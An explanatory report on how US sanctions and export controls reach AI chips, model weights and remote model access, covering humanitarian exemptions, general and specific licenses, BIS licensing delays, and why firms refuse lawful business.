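# Exemptions for Safety Research and Beneficial Uses under AI Export Controls

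## What sanctions and export controls restrict

Sanctions and export controls are laws that limit what people and firms may do across a country's borders, for reasons of national security or foreign policy. Sanctions ban dealings with named people, organizations, sectors or countries. Export controls require permission to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places, people or uses. The United States has used both for decades. In recent years it has extended export controls to the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence, and in 2026 to AI models.

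Sanctions and export controls usually don't forbid everything. Governments want medicine to reach people in sanctioned countries and scientists to keep publishing, so they write permissions and exemptions into the rules. With AI, they have to decide whether to do the same for other users, such as a university abroad that studies how models fail, a foreign government that tests a model before its agencies rely on it, or a hospital whose software already depends on one. Even if the law permits these uses, the firms that sell chips and run models may not keep serving them, because a permission doesn't oblige anyone to use it. The US Treasury's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) advises organizations that they may go ahead with an exempt or licensed transaction "consistent with their risk tolerance and internal policies," so a firm with little tolerance for risk may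 decline.

### Whom one may deal with, and what one may send

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, runs most US sanctions. It dates from December 1950, when President Truman blocked all Chinese and North Korean assets under US jurisdiction after China entered the Korean War. It administers dozens of programs, most under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Some restrict nearly all trade with a country, such as Cuba or North Korea. Others restrict dealings only with a particular sector, such as a country's defense industry, or only with listed people and companies.

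The main list is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, which has thousands of names. Americans may not do business with anyone on it and must block any property they hold that belongs to a listed person. A bank that blocks an account moves the money into a separate interest-bearing account, and the listed person still owns the money but cannot use it. OFAC also treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, even if the company is not on the list. A US company therefore has to find out who owns its customers, since a trading firm owned 30 percent by one listed person and 25 percent by another is blocked.

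OFAC's rules bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, everyone inside the United States, and US companies, including their foreign branches. Foreigners may not cause an American to break the rules. Under what OFAC calls secondary sanctions, it can also punish a foreign bank for dealing with a blocked person, for instance by cutting the bank off from accounts in the United States.

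Export controls start with the item being exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls civilian technology that also has military uses, while the State Department handles weapons and two other agencies handle nuclear equipment and know-how. BIS works through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a long catalogue of items called the Commerce Control List. An exporter must first determine whether the regulations cover the item and, if they do, whether it needs a license for the particular destination, recipient and use. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* makes clear that a covered item does not necessarily need a license, and many covered goods are exported without one.

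US export regulations cover everything inside the United States and every US-made item wherever it is. They also cover many foreign goods with controlled American content worth more than 25 percent of their value, or more than 10 percent for the most restricted destinations. Goods with no American parts can be covered too if they were made with certain American technology, software or factory equipment. BIS applies this last test to advanced AI chips shipped anywhere in the world, so a chip sent from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in the Gulf can need US government permission even if it never enters the United States.

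Mondaq's *What Every Multinational Should Know About US Export Controls* distinguishes export controls, which govern what a company may move or share, from sanctions, which govern whom it may deal with. One shipment can be subject to both. Most listed goods bound for Iran need a license from BIS, and OFAC separately prohibits sending them. According to BIS's *Iran export controls*, if OFAC authorizes the shipment, the exporter does not also need authorization from BIS.

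The European Union, the United Kingdom and China also run their own sanctions and export controls, and the United Nations Security Council adopts sanctions that UN member states carry out. Complying with one system gives no protection under another. Under BIS regulations, neither a US license nor a foreign one excuses a breach of the other country's law.

### Liability without fault

A firm can owe a civil penalty for breaking these rules unintentionally, a standard known as strict liability. The commentary *OFAC FAQ 65* quotes OFAC guidance under which a person may be civilly liable "even if such person did not know or have reason to know" that the law prohibited the transaction. In criminal cases, the government typically has to prove a wilful or knowing violation, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026). Knowledge also affects the size of a civil penalty, since OFAC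 weighs the circumstances when deciding how to respond.

For most sanctions programs, the civil maximum under IEEPA is $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC set the dollar amount in a rule in the Federal Register (2025). The maximum under other sanctions statutes ranges from $17,062, under a law on the diamond trade, to $1,876,699, under a law against foreign drug traffickers. The older law behind the Cuba program allows $111,308. For export-control violations, BIS's *Penalties* lists a maximum of $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Agencies normally raise these amounts every January, but Vought (2026), in the White House budget office memorandum *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told them to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had left statisticians without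 the October price index that the law uses to calculate the increase.

These are maximum penalties, and OFAC usually starts its calculation below them. If a firm reports its own violation and OFAC does not consider the case egregious, the starting point is half the value of the transaction, capped at $188,850. If the firm did not report the violation and OFAC considers the case egregious, the starting point is the legal maximum.

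But the amounts are per violation, so they add up. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity* describes a company that sent 74 shipments to a Chinese firm on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need a license to receive controlled goods. The exporter knew that the firm needed a license, but a data entry error kept its screening software from stopping the shipments. The firm was a testing contractor that a customer had chosen. At the current fixed amount, the maximum penalty for 74 violations is about $27.7 million.

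For large shipments, the maximum penalty is twice the value of the goods. In February 2026, the equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over chipmaking machines that reached China. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that this was the second-highest penalty in BIS's history and reflected the legal maximum, which implies the goods were worth roughly $126 million. A BIS official named Peters, quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*, nonetheless called the current maximums insufficient.

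Criminal penalties under both systems run up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in any transaction under the export regulations and makes it unlawful for others to take part in one with it. BIS can impose a temporary denial order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company. A firm that depends on selling chips abroad probably fears a denial order more than a fine. All of these risks fall on firms that proceed with a transaction they should have refused, and OFAC's penalty schedule includes no penalty for wrongly refusing one.

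### Five things an AI control can reach

Controls on AI can cover chips, model weights, remote access to chips, remote access to a model, or technical knowledge that one person passes to another. Export law was developed for physical goods and technical documents, so it fits some of these better than others. The difficulty is mostly in identifying the exporter. BIS defines an exporter as the person in the United States who has the authority to decide and control whether an item is sent out of the country. That person must determine whether a license is needed and, if so, get it.

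Export controls are fairly simple to apply to chips. A chip is a physical object that crosses a border, and the exporter is normally the American company that sells or ships it. When someone abroad sends the chip on to another country, BIS calls this a reexport and applies the same rules to the sender. BIS also counts a change of user or use within a foreign country as a transfer, so a data center operator that sells its servers to another company in the same country may need a license.

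Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They can be sent over a network or carried on a drive, and anyone who receives a copy can run and modify the model without further help from the developer. The exporter is whoever sends the copy, such as a developer that loads its model onto servers in another country. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a category for the weights of certain advanced closed models and extended it to weights that foreign data centers produce on controlled American chips. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau removed the category in November 2026. US export rules now control the most important chips by name but have no separate entry for the models trained on them.

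Remote access to chips is harder to classify. A customer abroad rents computing power in a data center, sends in code and data, and receives results, while the chips stay in place. In an advisory opinion answering a company's questions, BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing power is not an export, because the provider ships or transmits nothing controlled to the customer. The provider also does not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The customer benefits from sending the results out of the data center, which would point to the customer as their exporter, but the definition of an exporter requires a person in the United States. BIS did not treat the provider as the exporter either, so on the facts it considered, results sent to a customer abroad had no exporter.

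Even under the opinion, a provider needs a license if it knows that its service will directly help someone build chemical or biological weapons, or missiles in certain countries. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. BIS also warned that OFAC might require a license for the same service, so a company on OFAC's list cannot rent American computing power even where BIS sees no export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), reads BIS's November 2026 remote-access rule as narrowing the old position without overturning it, because the new license requirement applies to the chips in a data center and to whoever ships or transfers them.

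A user with remote access to a model sends prompts and gets back text, code or images, while the weights remain on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. The closest precedent is BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which dealt with foreign customers who used a program on an American server without downloading it. BIS concluded that this was not an export of software but might involve an export of technology, meaning technical information. By that reasoning, a developer whose model answers prompts from abroad exports nothing unless the answers contain controlled information.

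The Commerce Department took a different view in June 2026, when it placed export controls on foreign nationals' access to two models from the developer Anthropic and so treated the developer as an exporter. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the export in such cases as access to a capability, whereas the older rules assumed possession of a thing, and considers it debatable whether existing law supports the department's reading. If it does, businesses other than developers are also affected. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a business that builds a controlled model into its own software could itself be exporting whenever foreign employees use that software.

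### The foreign engineer in the laboratory

Export controls can apply to technical knowledge shared within the United States. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* counts the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, a laboratory needs a license if it intends to share controlled technology with a foreign national and would need a license to send the same technology to that person's home country. Suppose a laboratory in California employs an engineer with Chinese citizenship on a work visa, and it has equipment plans that it could not send to China without a license. If a colleague shows her the plans on a screen and explains them, the laboratory has made a deemed export to China and needed a license before the conversation began, even though the plans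 never left the building.

SLAC's *Deemed Export*, which the US national laboratory gives its staff, lists reading specifications, conversation, correspondence and hands-on training with controlled equipment among the forms of release. Giving someone a password that opens the plans requires the same permission as giving them the plans. The engineer may still walk past the machine if seeing it reveals nothing controlled, and she may run a compiled program, because the rule covers source code but not compiled code.

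Whether the laboratory needs a license depends on her legal status as well as on what she sees. BIS goes by the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so if she had since become a permanent resident of Canada, the laboratory would be exporting to Canada and might need no license. According to BIS's licensing guidelines, the rule does not apply to US permanent residents or to people with protected status under immigration law, such as refugees, so it would no longer cover her if she got a US green card. To comply, an employer therefore has to know the immigration history of the people it hires.

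If a foreign researcher at a laboratory asks an AI model a question without seeing its weights or source code, the exchange is hard to classify as a release under the wording of the regulation unless the answer contains controlled technology. The laboratory cannot know whether it does until the model has replied.

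## How licenses and humanitarian exemptions permit exceptions

How far a firm or charity can rely on a permission depends largely on who can revoke it. If Congress writes an exemption into a statute, only Congress can remove it. An exemption in a UN Security Council resolution stands until the Council votes to end it. Licenses are less secure, because the agency that issues them can also withdraw them. A general license is published and covers anyone who meets its conditions, with no need to apply. A specific license covers one applicant and one described transaction.

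### Exemptions in statute

Congress passed the Berman Amendment in 1988 and widened it in 1994. It bars the President from using IEEPA, the law behind most US sanctions, to regulate or prohibit trade in "information or informational materials" with any country. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks and news wire feeds, in any format. Anyone may rely on the exemption without applying or reporting, and it has no end date. Courts enforce it against the government. In 2020, two federal judges blocked restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, in part because the amendment protects the kinds of material people share there.

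OFAC reads the amendment narrowly. Its regulations do not exempt works that are incomplete when the parties make their deal, so an American publisher could print a finished Iranian novel but could not commission one or substantially rework it. After publishers and authors sued in 2004, OFAC issued a general license for most of these activities. News feeds are also exempt, but a company needs a specific license to supply the equipment for setting one up in Iran, under a rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Exportation of equipment and services relating to information and informational materials*.

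The amendment would probably give an AI developer little help. It limits IEEPA, but BIS acts under a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. OFAC also reads the amendment as covering only material that already exists, a requirement that is hard to meet when a model writes its answer after the customer asks.

A separate statute, the Trade Sanctions Reform and Export Enhancement Act of 2000, limits sanctions on food, medicine and medical devices. The President may not impose new unilateral sanctions on these goods without reporting to Congress 60 days ahead and getting its approval by joint resolution. An approved sanction lapses after two years unless Congress renews it. These limits have exceptions, including for hostilities and for items with weapons uses.

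Under the act, exporters to countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran, still need a license, normally for one year. The act requires that the license's terms be hardly stricter than those of a general license. For Iran, OFAC meets the license requirement mainly through a standing general license that covers most food, medicine and medical devices. Exporters do not have to apply for it, but they must ship within 12 months of signing the contract.

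Whether the President can override a statutory exemption depends on its wording. The Berman Amendment gives the President no power to override its exemption. IEEPA also exempts donations of food, clothing and medicine meant to relieve suffering, but the President can override that exemption by finding that donations would seriously impair the response to the emergency. President Bush made this finding in the main counterterrorism order of September 2001.

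### An exemption from the Security Council

On December 9, 2022, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2664 by 14 votes, with India abstaining. It permits the payments, goods and services needed for humanitarian assistance, or for other activities that support basic human needs, even if they would otherwise breach a UN asset freeze. An aid agency can therefore pay a port fee to a ministry whose head is on a UN sanctions list.

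The resolution gives this permission to UN bodies, other international organizations, humanitarian organizations with observer status at the General Assembly, and nongovernmental organizations that take part in UN-coordinated appeals and response plans. Their employees, grantees and implementing partners can also use it while acting in that role. A charity that works outside the UN's plans isn't covered unless a sanctions committee adds it. Nobody has to apply, but providers must make reasonable efforts to keep benefits from reaching listed people. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator briefs the sanctions committees every year. The permission applies only to asset freezes, so an aid group that wants to send metal equipment to North Korea still needs the relevant committee's consent under a separate UN trade ban.

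The humanitarian exemption from UN sanctions has no end date. The Security Council at first limited it to two years for sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaida, but removed that limit in December 2024 with Resolution 2761. Ending the exemption would take another resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto.

Banks and charities follow national law, so governments had to add the resolution's exemption to their own rules. OFAC did so on December 20, 2022, by adding general licenses to many of its sanctions programs, including some with no UN counterpart. British regulations took effect on February 9, 2023. On February 14, the European Union amended the sanctions it adopts from the UN, and at the end of March it began adding similar exemptions to some of its own. The Council would have to vote to end the UN exemption, but OFAC can withdraw its licenses by itself. Doing so could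 put the United States in breach of the resolution.

### The Iran communications license, clause by clause

In March 2010, OFAC permitted Americans to provide Iranians with free internet services for personal communication. It extended this permission to paid services in 2013 and revised it in 2014. OFAC issued *General License D-2* on September 23, 2022, during the protests over Mahsa Amini's death and the internet blackouts that accompanied them. The new license dropped the word "personal," so firms no longer had to decide whether a message was private or for business. In May 2024, OFAC moved the license into its permanent regulations with some changes, which it explained in its *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024). CustomsMobile's *Certain services, software, and hardware incident to communications* contains the full text now in force.

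| Clause of D-2 | What it does | Change in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Permits free and paid services for communicating over the internet, such as chat, email, social media, video calls, e-learning and automated translation, plus cloud services that support these or any other lawful transaction with Iran | None |
| (a)(2) | Permits software for the same purposes if it is not on the Commerce Control List, or is there only as mass-market encryption software | Adds published software that falls outside BIS's rules |
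| (a)(3) and annex | Permits eleven categories of equipment and software, including phones, home routers, laptops, antivirus programs and tools against censorship | Caps the computing power of laptops and tablets |
| (a)(4) | Permits internet connections below commercial grade | None |
| (a)(5) | Lets travelers bring devices back to the United States | Adds imports into third countries |
| (a)(6) | Permits the Iranian government only services and software that are free and open to the public | None |
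| (b) | Excludes other supplies to the government, blocked persons, commercial-grade connections, hosting for Iranian commercial websites, domain names for anyone in Iran, and anything that needs a BIS license because of its user or use | Limits the domain-name exclusion to the government and blocked persons |
| (c) | Lets US banks process related payments if they do not debit or credit an Iranian account | None |
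| (d) | Lets OFAC consider specific licenses for other work that supports internet freedom | None |

The 2024 version also permits repairs outside Iran, because it had been unclear whether an American company could lawfully fix an Iranian's phone.

The license, which is meant for ordinary people, now excludes any laptop or tablet above one weighted teraflop, a measure of calculating speed used in export rules. OFAC was worried that someone could connect many permitted machines into a powerful computer, but the cap applies to each machine and doesn't limit how many a buyer can collect.

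Cloud companies have a harder problem, because they often don't know what their customers' customers are doing. OFAC's May 2024 guidance lets a cloud company rely on the license if it checks, using information it has in the ordinary course of business, that its non-Iranian customer is not blocked and offers a permitted kind of service. The company does not normally have to examine each Iranian end user. This check is enough if the customer runs a news site or a virtual private network. If the customer sells payroll software to Iran, the cloud company must look into whether its own support is a prohibited export, because OFAC does not regard payroll software as a communications tool. OFAC does accept office software such as word processors. Each program in a bundle has to qualify separately.

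Neither the license nor this guidance mentions AI. The listed services are examples, so an unlisted service can also qualify. An AI translator seems to qualify, since automated translation is on the list, and a tutoring system could qualify as e-learning. A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify. A user who asks one to summarize a contract is communicating with a machine, and may be using it for much the same work as the business software that OFAC excludes.

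If BIS decided to control a model, the license would cover even less. Software qualifies only if it is not on BIS's control list or is listed there as mass-market encryption software. The clause on services has no such condition, so remote access to a model could qualify when a download would not. But the license covers neither if BIS requires a permit because of who the user is or how they would use the model.

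GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, is cautious about relying on the general license. It has classified its AI coding assistant, Copilot, as mass-market encryption software, a class the license accepts. But its policy still rules out supplying Copilot to Iran without authorization, and doesn't identify the general license as sufficient.

A company that uses the general license doesn't have to notify OFAC, but it must keep records of its transactions. The required retention period has been ten years since March 2025. If the company misreads the license, it can face a civil penalty even if it wasn't at fault.

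### How quickly OFAC can withdraw a general license

OFAC can amend or revoke a license at any time, and in 2026 it did so repeatedly with Iran. OFAC's *Issuance of Iran-related General License* (2026) announced a license permitting trade in Iranian oil through August 21. OFAC's *Issuance of Amended Iran-related General License* (2026) revoked that license on July 7, sixteen days after it was issued and well before its stated end date, and replaced it with one for winding the trade down.

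On August 24, OFAC suspended five older general licenses indefinitely, citing Iran's attacks on US partners and its weapons programs among other reasons. The licenses covered academic exchanges and online courses, conferences, sports exchanges, personal remittances, and educational work in third countries. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2026) put the suspension into effect the same day, two days before its publication in the Federal Register. OFAC held no public consultation because the law exempts rules that involve foreign affairs. Users had 15 days, until September 8, to wind down what they had begun. Two of the licenses had been in place since 2013 and 2014, so this could include long-running university programs for Iranian students.

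OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) records further suspensions on September 8, including the permission for emergency ship repairs and the licensing policy for aircraft safety. A safety purpose evidently did not protect a permission from suspension. The communications license is not among those suspended.

### A specific license from OFAC

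An applicant for a specific license files through OFAC's website, describing the transaction and identifying the parties. OFAC may then consult the State Department or other agencies on foreign policy. No statute sets a general deadline for its decision. A license covers only the applicant and the facts described in the application, and it usually has conditions and an end date. An applicant who is denied can go to court or ask OFAC to reconsider, but the agency has no formal appeal process.

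GitHub went through this process for Iran. In July 2019 it restricted private repositories and paid accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions, but left public repositories open. GeekWire's *Microsoft-owned GitHub restricts accounts* quotes GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, calling the effects "painful." The restrictions were based on where users lived or were located, not on their nationality, according to Silicon Republic's *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea* (2019).

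GitHub argued to OFAC that shared code serves the American policy of promoting the free flow of information. On January 5, 2021, GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced a license to offer all its services, free and paid, to individuals and organizations in Iran. Friedman said the effort took two years, and the announcement came about 17 months after the restrictions. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) describes the license as significant because activists and dissidents depend on secure internet tools.

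Even with the license, GitHub could not serve blocked persons or certain government officials, and the companies that process its payments could refuse cards from Iran. The license also did not cover GitHub's competitors, because a specific license applies only to its holder. Twenty months later, OFAC issued General License D-2, which included "collaboration platforms" among its examples. GitHub (2022) welcomed it for making it possible for other platforms to serve users in Iran.

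GitHub had also sought licenses for Syria and Crimea. Developers in Syria got the paid and private features back only when the United States relaxed its rules for the whole country, more than four years after the Iran license. GitHub then offered them Copilot too. Its paid services remain restricted in Crimea. GitHub got only one of the three licenses it wanted, even with Microsoft as its owner, so a small research group should probably not count on getting any.

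OFAC would now be much less willing to approve the same application. When it suspended the five general licenses in August 2026, it told people who wanted to continue their activities to apply for specific licenses. Seventeen days later, OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) introduced a presumption of denial for Iran applications. The presumption does not apply to licenses that the law requires, which should include those under the food and medicine act, or in certain circumstances, such as a risk to life or environmental safety. A professor who lost the general license for conferences could still apply for a specific license, but OFAC would presume denial.

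### A license from BIS

Some exporters do not have to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license because they qualify for a license exception, the export-control counterpart of a general license. BIS's *License Exceptions* defines it as an authorization to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a license. The exporter decides whether it qualifies and keeps the records, normally for five years. BIS can narrow or remove an exception by changing its regulations.

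Everyone else applies online, stating the item, the recipient and the intended use. Unlike OFAC, BIS has set deadlines. It must act on an application or refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy within nine days of registering it. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats silence as no objection. If the agencies disagree, a committee chaired by a Commerce Department official decides. An agency that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a higher committee, then to a board of cabinet members, and finally to the President.

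BIS must resolve a license application or send it to the President within 90 days. The 90-day period pauses in some circumstances, such as while officials check the foreign recipient. If BIS misses the deadline, the applicant does not get the license by default.

Before BIS denies a license application, it tells the applicant why and allows 20 days for a response. The applicant can appeal a final denial to the Under Secretary who heads the bureau. An approved license usually lasts four years and often has conditions, such as a limit on who may use the item. BIS can suspend or revoke a license without notice.

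### The 2026 backlog

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 38 days per license application in fiscal year 2023 and denied 2 percent of 37,943 applications, according to MarineLink. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 62 days for about 30,500 applications in 2025. BIS presents this as a good result, well below 90 days and close to the 2024 average of 60, in a year with a 43-day government shutdown. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Processing Focusing on National Security, Safety*, BIS prioritized applications needed for national security and the safety of life and property during a shutdown, and exporters could request priority with a short justification.

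Companies describe much longer waits. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports on a July survey of 31 firms for the US-China Business Council. Two thirds had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years. *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*, from the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, cites a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which 58 percent of respondents faced average reviews of more than 180 days.

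The official average and the surveys can both be right. BIS's average covers only applications it has processed, so an application that has waited 18 months without a decision does not raise the average. The surveys may overstate delays, because firms with a stuck application have more reason to answer, and members of a council on trade with China are likely to file the most contentious applications. A typical application probably takes about two months, but a sensitive one may take an unpredictable amount of time. An application to send advanced AI chips or a controlled model abroad would more likely be sensitive.

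Responsibility for the slowdown is also disputed. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, blames the current leadership for the rise in the average from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025. But if the average was already 60 days in 2024, most of that increase came before President Trump returned to office.

However, BIS did process fewer applications in 2025. A Bloomberg investigation, published in Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, found that BIS had lost 19 percent of its staff since 2024 and had told licensing officers to stop processing applications for a period in early 2025. Several people told Bloomberg that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. A person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that closer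 political control had caused a backlog, and pointed to the shutdown and a 15 percent drop in applications.

Chipmakers reported that licenses for exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. A person familiar with the bureau replied that chips for allies need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If that is correct, the 76-day average covers unusual shipments, not ordinary trade with friendly countries.

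Delays also affect people already in the United States. In Zheng's survey, 35 percent of companies cited slow licenses for deemed exports to foreign staff. Companies also reported trouble recruiting foreigners and staffing research projects. If such a control covered an AI laboratory's work, a researcher could wait months after joining the staff to start the project she was hired for.

A bill introduced in April 2026 by Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, would require BIS to decide license applications within 90 days. According to Congress.wiki's *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), BIS would also have to explain the delay to any applicant still waiting after 120 days and publish its processing times every quarter. The explanation would help a company plan, but its application could remain undecided.

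### Speed against control

A general license takes effect when the agency publishes it, and a small charity can use it on the same terms as Microsoft. But the government doesn't review each case, so it has to set conditions in advance, often without ever learning who uses the license. This explains much of the drafting of the Iran communications license, including its long exclusions for the Iranian government and, since 2024, its cap on laptops. It also explains why the license fits new technology badly. OFAC listed the services it knew in 2022, and users have to guess whether others are covered.

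With a specific license, officials review the facts before an export takes place. They can approve one university and refuse another, or require the applicant to report on how it uses the item. This suits cases where a single mistake would be serious, such as handing over the weights of a powerful model, but it can be too slow for urgent work. A foreign team that wants to test a newly released model could wait two months, the average time for a BIS decision, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

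Specific and general licenses both give some certainty. A firm with a specific license can show a cautious bank a document that names it, while a firm using a general license relies on the public text and its own lawyer's reading of it. Many firms prefer a specific license, even for activities that the general license already covers.

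## Why firms refuse business that the law allows

Some firms turn down lawful business because they have misread the rules. Others know the rules permit it but refuse because they could lose much more than they would earn. People who work on sanctions call both overcompliance. *Sanctions Overcompliance* (Verdier, 2023) gives several examples. A US bank may end all business with a Russian bank when the sanctions only stop it from holding certain accounts for that bank. It may drop another bank because OFAC has listed one of that bank's executives. A European company may follow US sanctions that don't bind it.

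### The firm's calculation

A firm that cares only about profit serves a customer if:

*margin > cost of checking + (perceived chance of a violation × penalty)*

The margin is what the firm earns from the sale before these costs. Checking means finding out who owns the customer, what the customer will do with the product and whether a license applies. In Verdier's version of the comparison, the firm multiplies the penalty by its estimate of the chance of successful enforcement.

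Suppose a software company could earn $5,000 from a customer in a country under partial sanctions, and checking whether the sale is legal would cost $2,000. The company thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that it will make a mistake and pay a $10 million penalty. The expected penalty is $10,000 and the total expected cost is $12,000, so the company refuses. If it put the chance at 0.02 percent, the expected penalty would be $2,000 and the total expected cost $4,000, so it would serve the customer for an expected profit of $1,000.

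The company's decision changes at a risk of 0.03 percent, or about 1 in 3,300. Few firms have made enough of these sales to know whether their own risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5,000, so they are largely guessing. According to Verdier, a firm that can't estimate the risk of one transaction falls back on a vague estimate for a whole category, such as everyone from a particular country. An individual customer can do little to change that estimate.

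The cost of checking a small transaction can be enough to prevent it. A bank that would earn $50 on a transfer and spend $200 checking it loses money even if it is certain that the transfer is legal. Verdier thinks most humanitarian payments may be like this, and so expects clearer licenses to have only a limited effect. An AI developer that gives a foreign safety researcher free access to a model earns nothing from it, so it will agree only if the research or the goodwill is worth more to it than the checking and the risk.

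A $10 million penalty for one small sale is unlikely, since it would take 27 violations at the maximum of $377,700 each. But banks remember much larger cases. Smith and Poplin (2023), in *Keeping Sanctions "Smart"*, report that BNP Paribas forfeited more than $8.8 billion in 2015 and paid a $140 million fine over transactions for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients under sanctions. HSBC paid $1.9 billion and Standard Chartered $667 million. In many such cases, foreign banks had removed the names of sanctioned parties from payment messages, so an honest mistake about a medicine license would probably cost far less. Still, a bank that lost its access to dollars could go out of business, and compliance officers don't want to rely on the government being lenient.

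The rules also leave firms unsure what counts as a violation. The Commerce Department fined FedEx for delivering packages that contained controlled goods to places including Syria and China. FedEx protested that it carries millions of packages a day and doesn't know what is in them. In 2022, a federal appeals court upheld the department's position that strict liability extends to companies that aid an export violation. Verdier concludes that leaving a market may sometimes be the only practical way to control this risk. A cloud company that can't see what its customers run on its servers has a similar problem.

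Firms also have to guess what the rules will be next year. *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex* (2025) points out that a foreign venture can take years to set up, because a company must first find partners, a bank and a way to ship its goods. Such a company has little use for a license that OFAC may revoke after sixteen days, as it did with a license for Iranian oil in 2026.

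### Other people's refusals

The formula treats the firm as one person weighing their own money, but a bank's decision passes through several people whose interests differ from the bank's. *A Private-Sector Perspective*, which draws on its author's experience advising companies, describes what happens when an aid group working in Afghanistan asks for an account.

The bank first sends long questionnaires and researches the group, which can take weeks or months. Its compliance officers then ask the group to show that the Taliban have no direct or indirect part in its work. They screen every name in the group's documents and payments against sanctions lists and check possible matches by hand. Senior managers make the decision, sometimes after paying for outside legal advice. If they accept the group, regulators may ask how the bank is managing the risk, and auditors visit more often and make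 findings that can affect the managers' performance reviews. Compliance officers take a personal risk only if they recommend the account.

To send dollars abroad, the bank also normally needs a correspondent account, which is an account at another bank through which it makes payments. The correspondent bank can stop a payment and ask questions, or decide that a bank with customers in Afghanistan is too risky. A sale of medicine also needs a supplier, a shipper and often an insurer. Suppose the sale needs five firms, and each would agree four times out of five. If they decide independently, all five agree only 33 percent of the time. A better license for the supplier would not make the other four more likely to agree.

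Contracts can spread one firm's caution to others. Lenders often forbid borrowers to use a loan for any business involving a sanctions target, even lawful business. A bank may also have promised the government to do more than the law requires. In its 2012 settlement, HSBC agreed to screen customers against OFAC's lists in every country and every currency.

Firms also refuse lawful business to protect their reputations. More than 1,200 companies left Russia or cut back there after it invaded Ukraine, and Verdier thinks many would have done so without any sanctions. A license has little effect on a firm that leaves because its customers are angry.

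Firms don't always give their true reasons for refusing lawful business. The European Union forbids its companies to comply with certain US sanctions, including some on Iran and Cuba. A European company that fears US penalties more than EU ones may therefore stop all business in the sanctioned country and cite the risk to its reputation or the risk of money laundering. Company statements are thus weak evidence of motives, although many studies of overcompliance have to rely on them.

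### Medicine and dressings for Iran

The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and had restored its sanctions by November, but medicine remained exempt. Human Rights Watch interviewed 27 people for *Maximum Pressure* (2019), including doctors, importers, drug company staff and sanctions lawyers. Iran didn't respond to a request to visit. The researchers also wrote to 27 companies that had sold medical products in Iran. Three declined to give information and the rest didn't answer.

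The most direct evidence is letters that suppliers sent to Iranian buyers. A French maker of starch for medical uses stopped all sales to Iran because it feared for its business in the United States. The German branch of JRS Pharma wrote that its banks would no longer accept any payment linked to Iran. Iran's foreign minister, who had an obvious interest in the matter, selected and published these letters and two others. Human Rights Watch itself saw correspondence in which banks refused humanitarian transactions in two further cases.

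One of its interviewees, a lawyer who represented European companies trading with Iran, had to threaten British banks with lawsuits to get exempt payments through. The threat was often enough, which suggests that those banks faced no legal obstacle, because a bank that believed a payment was illegal would hardly make it to avoid a lawsuit.

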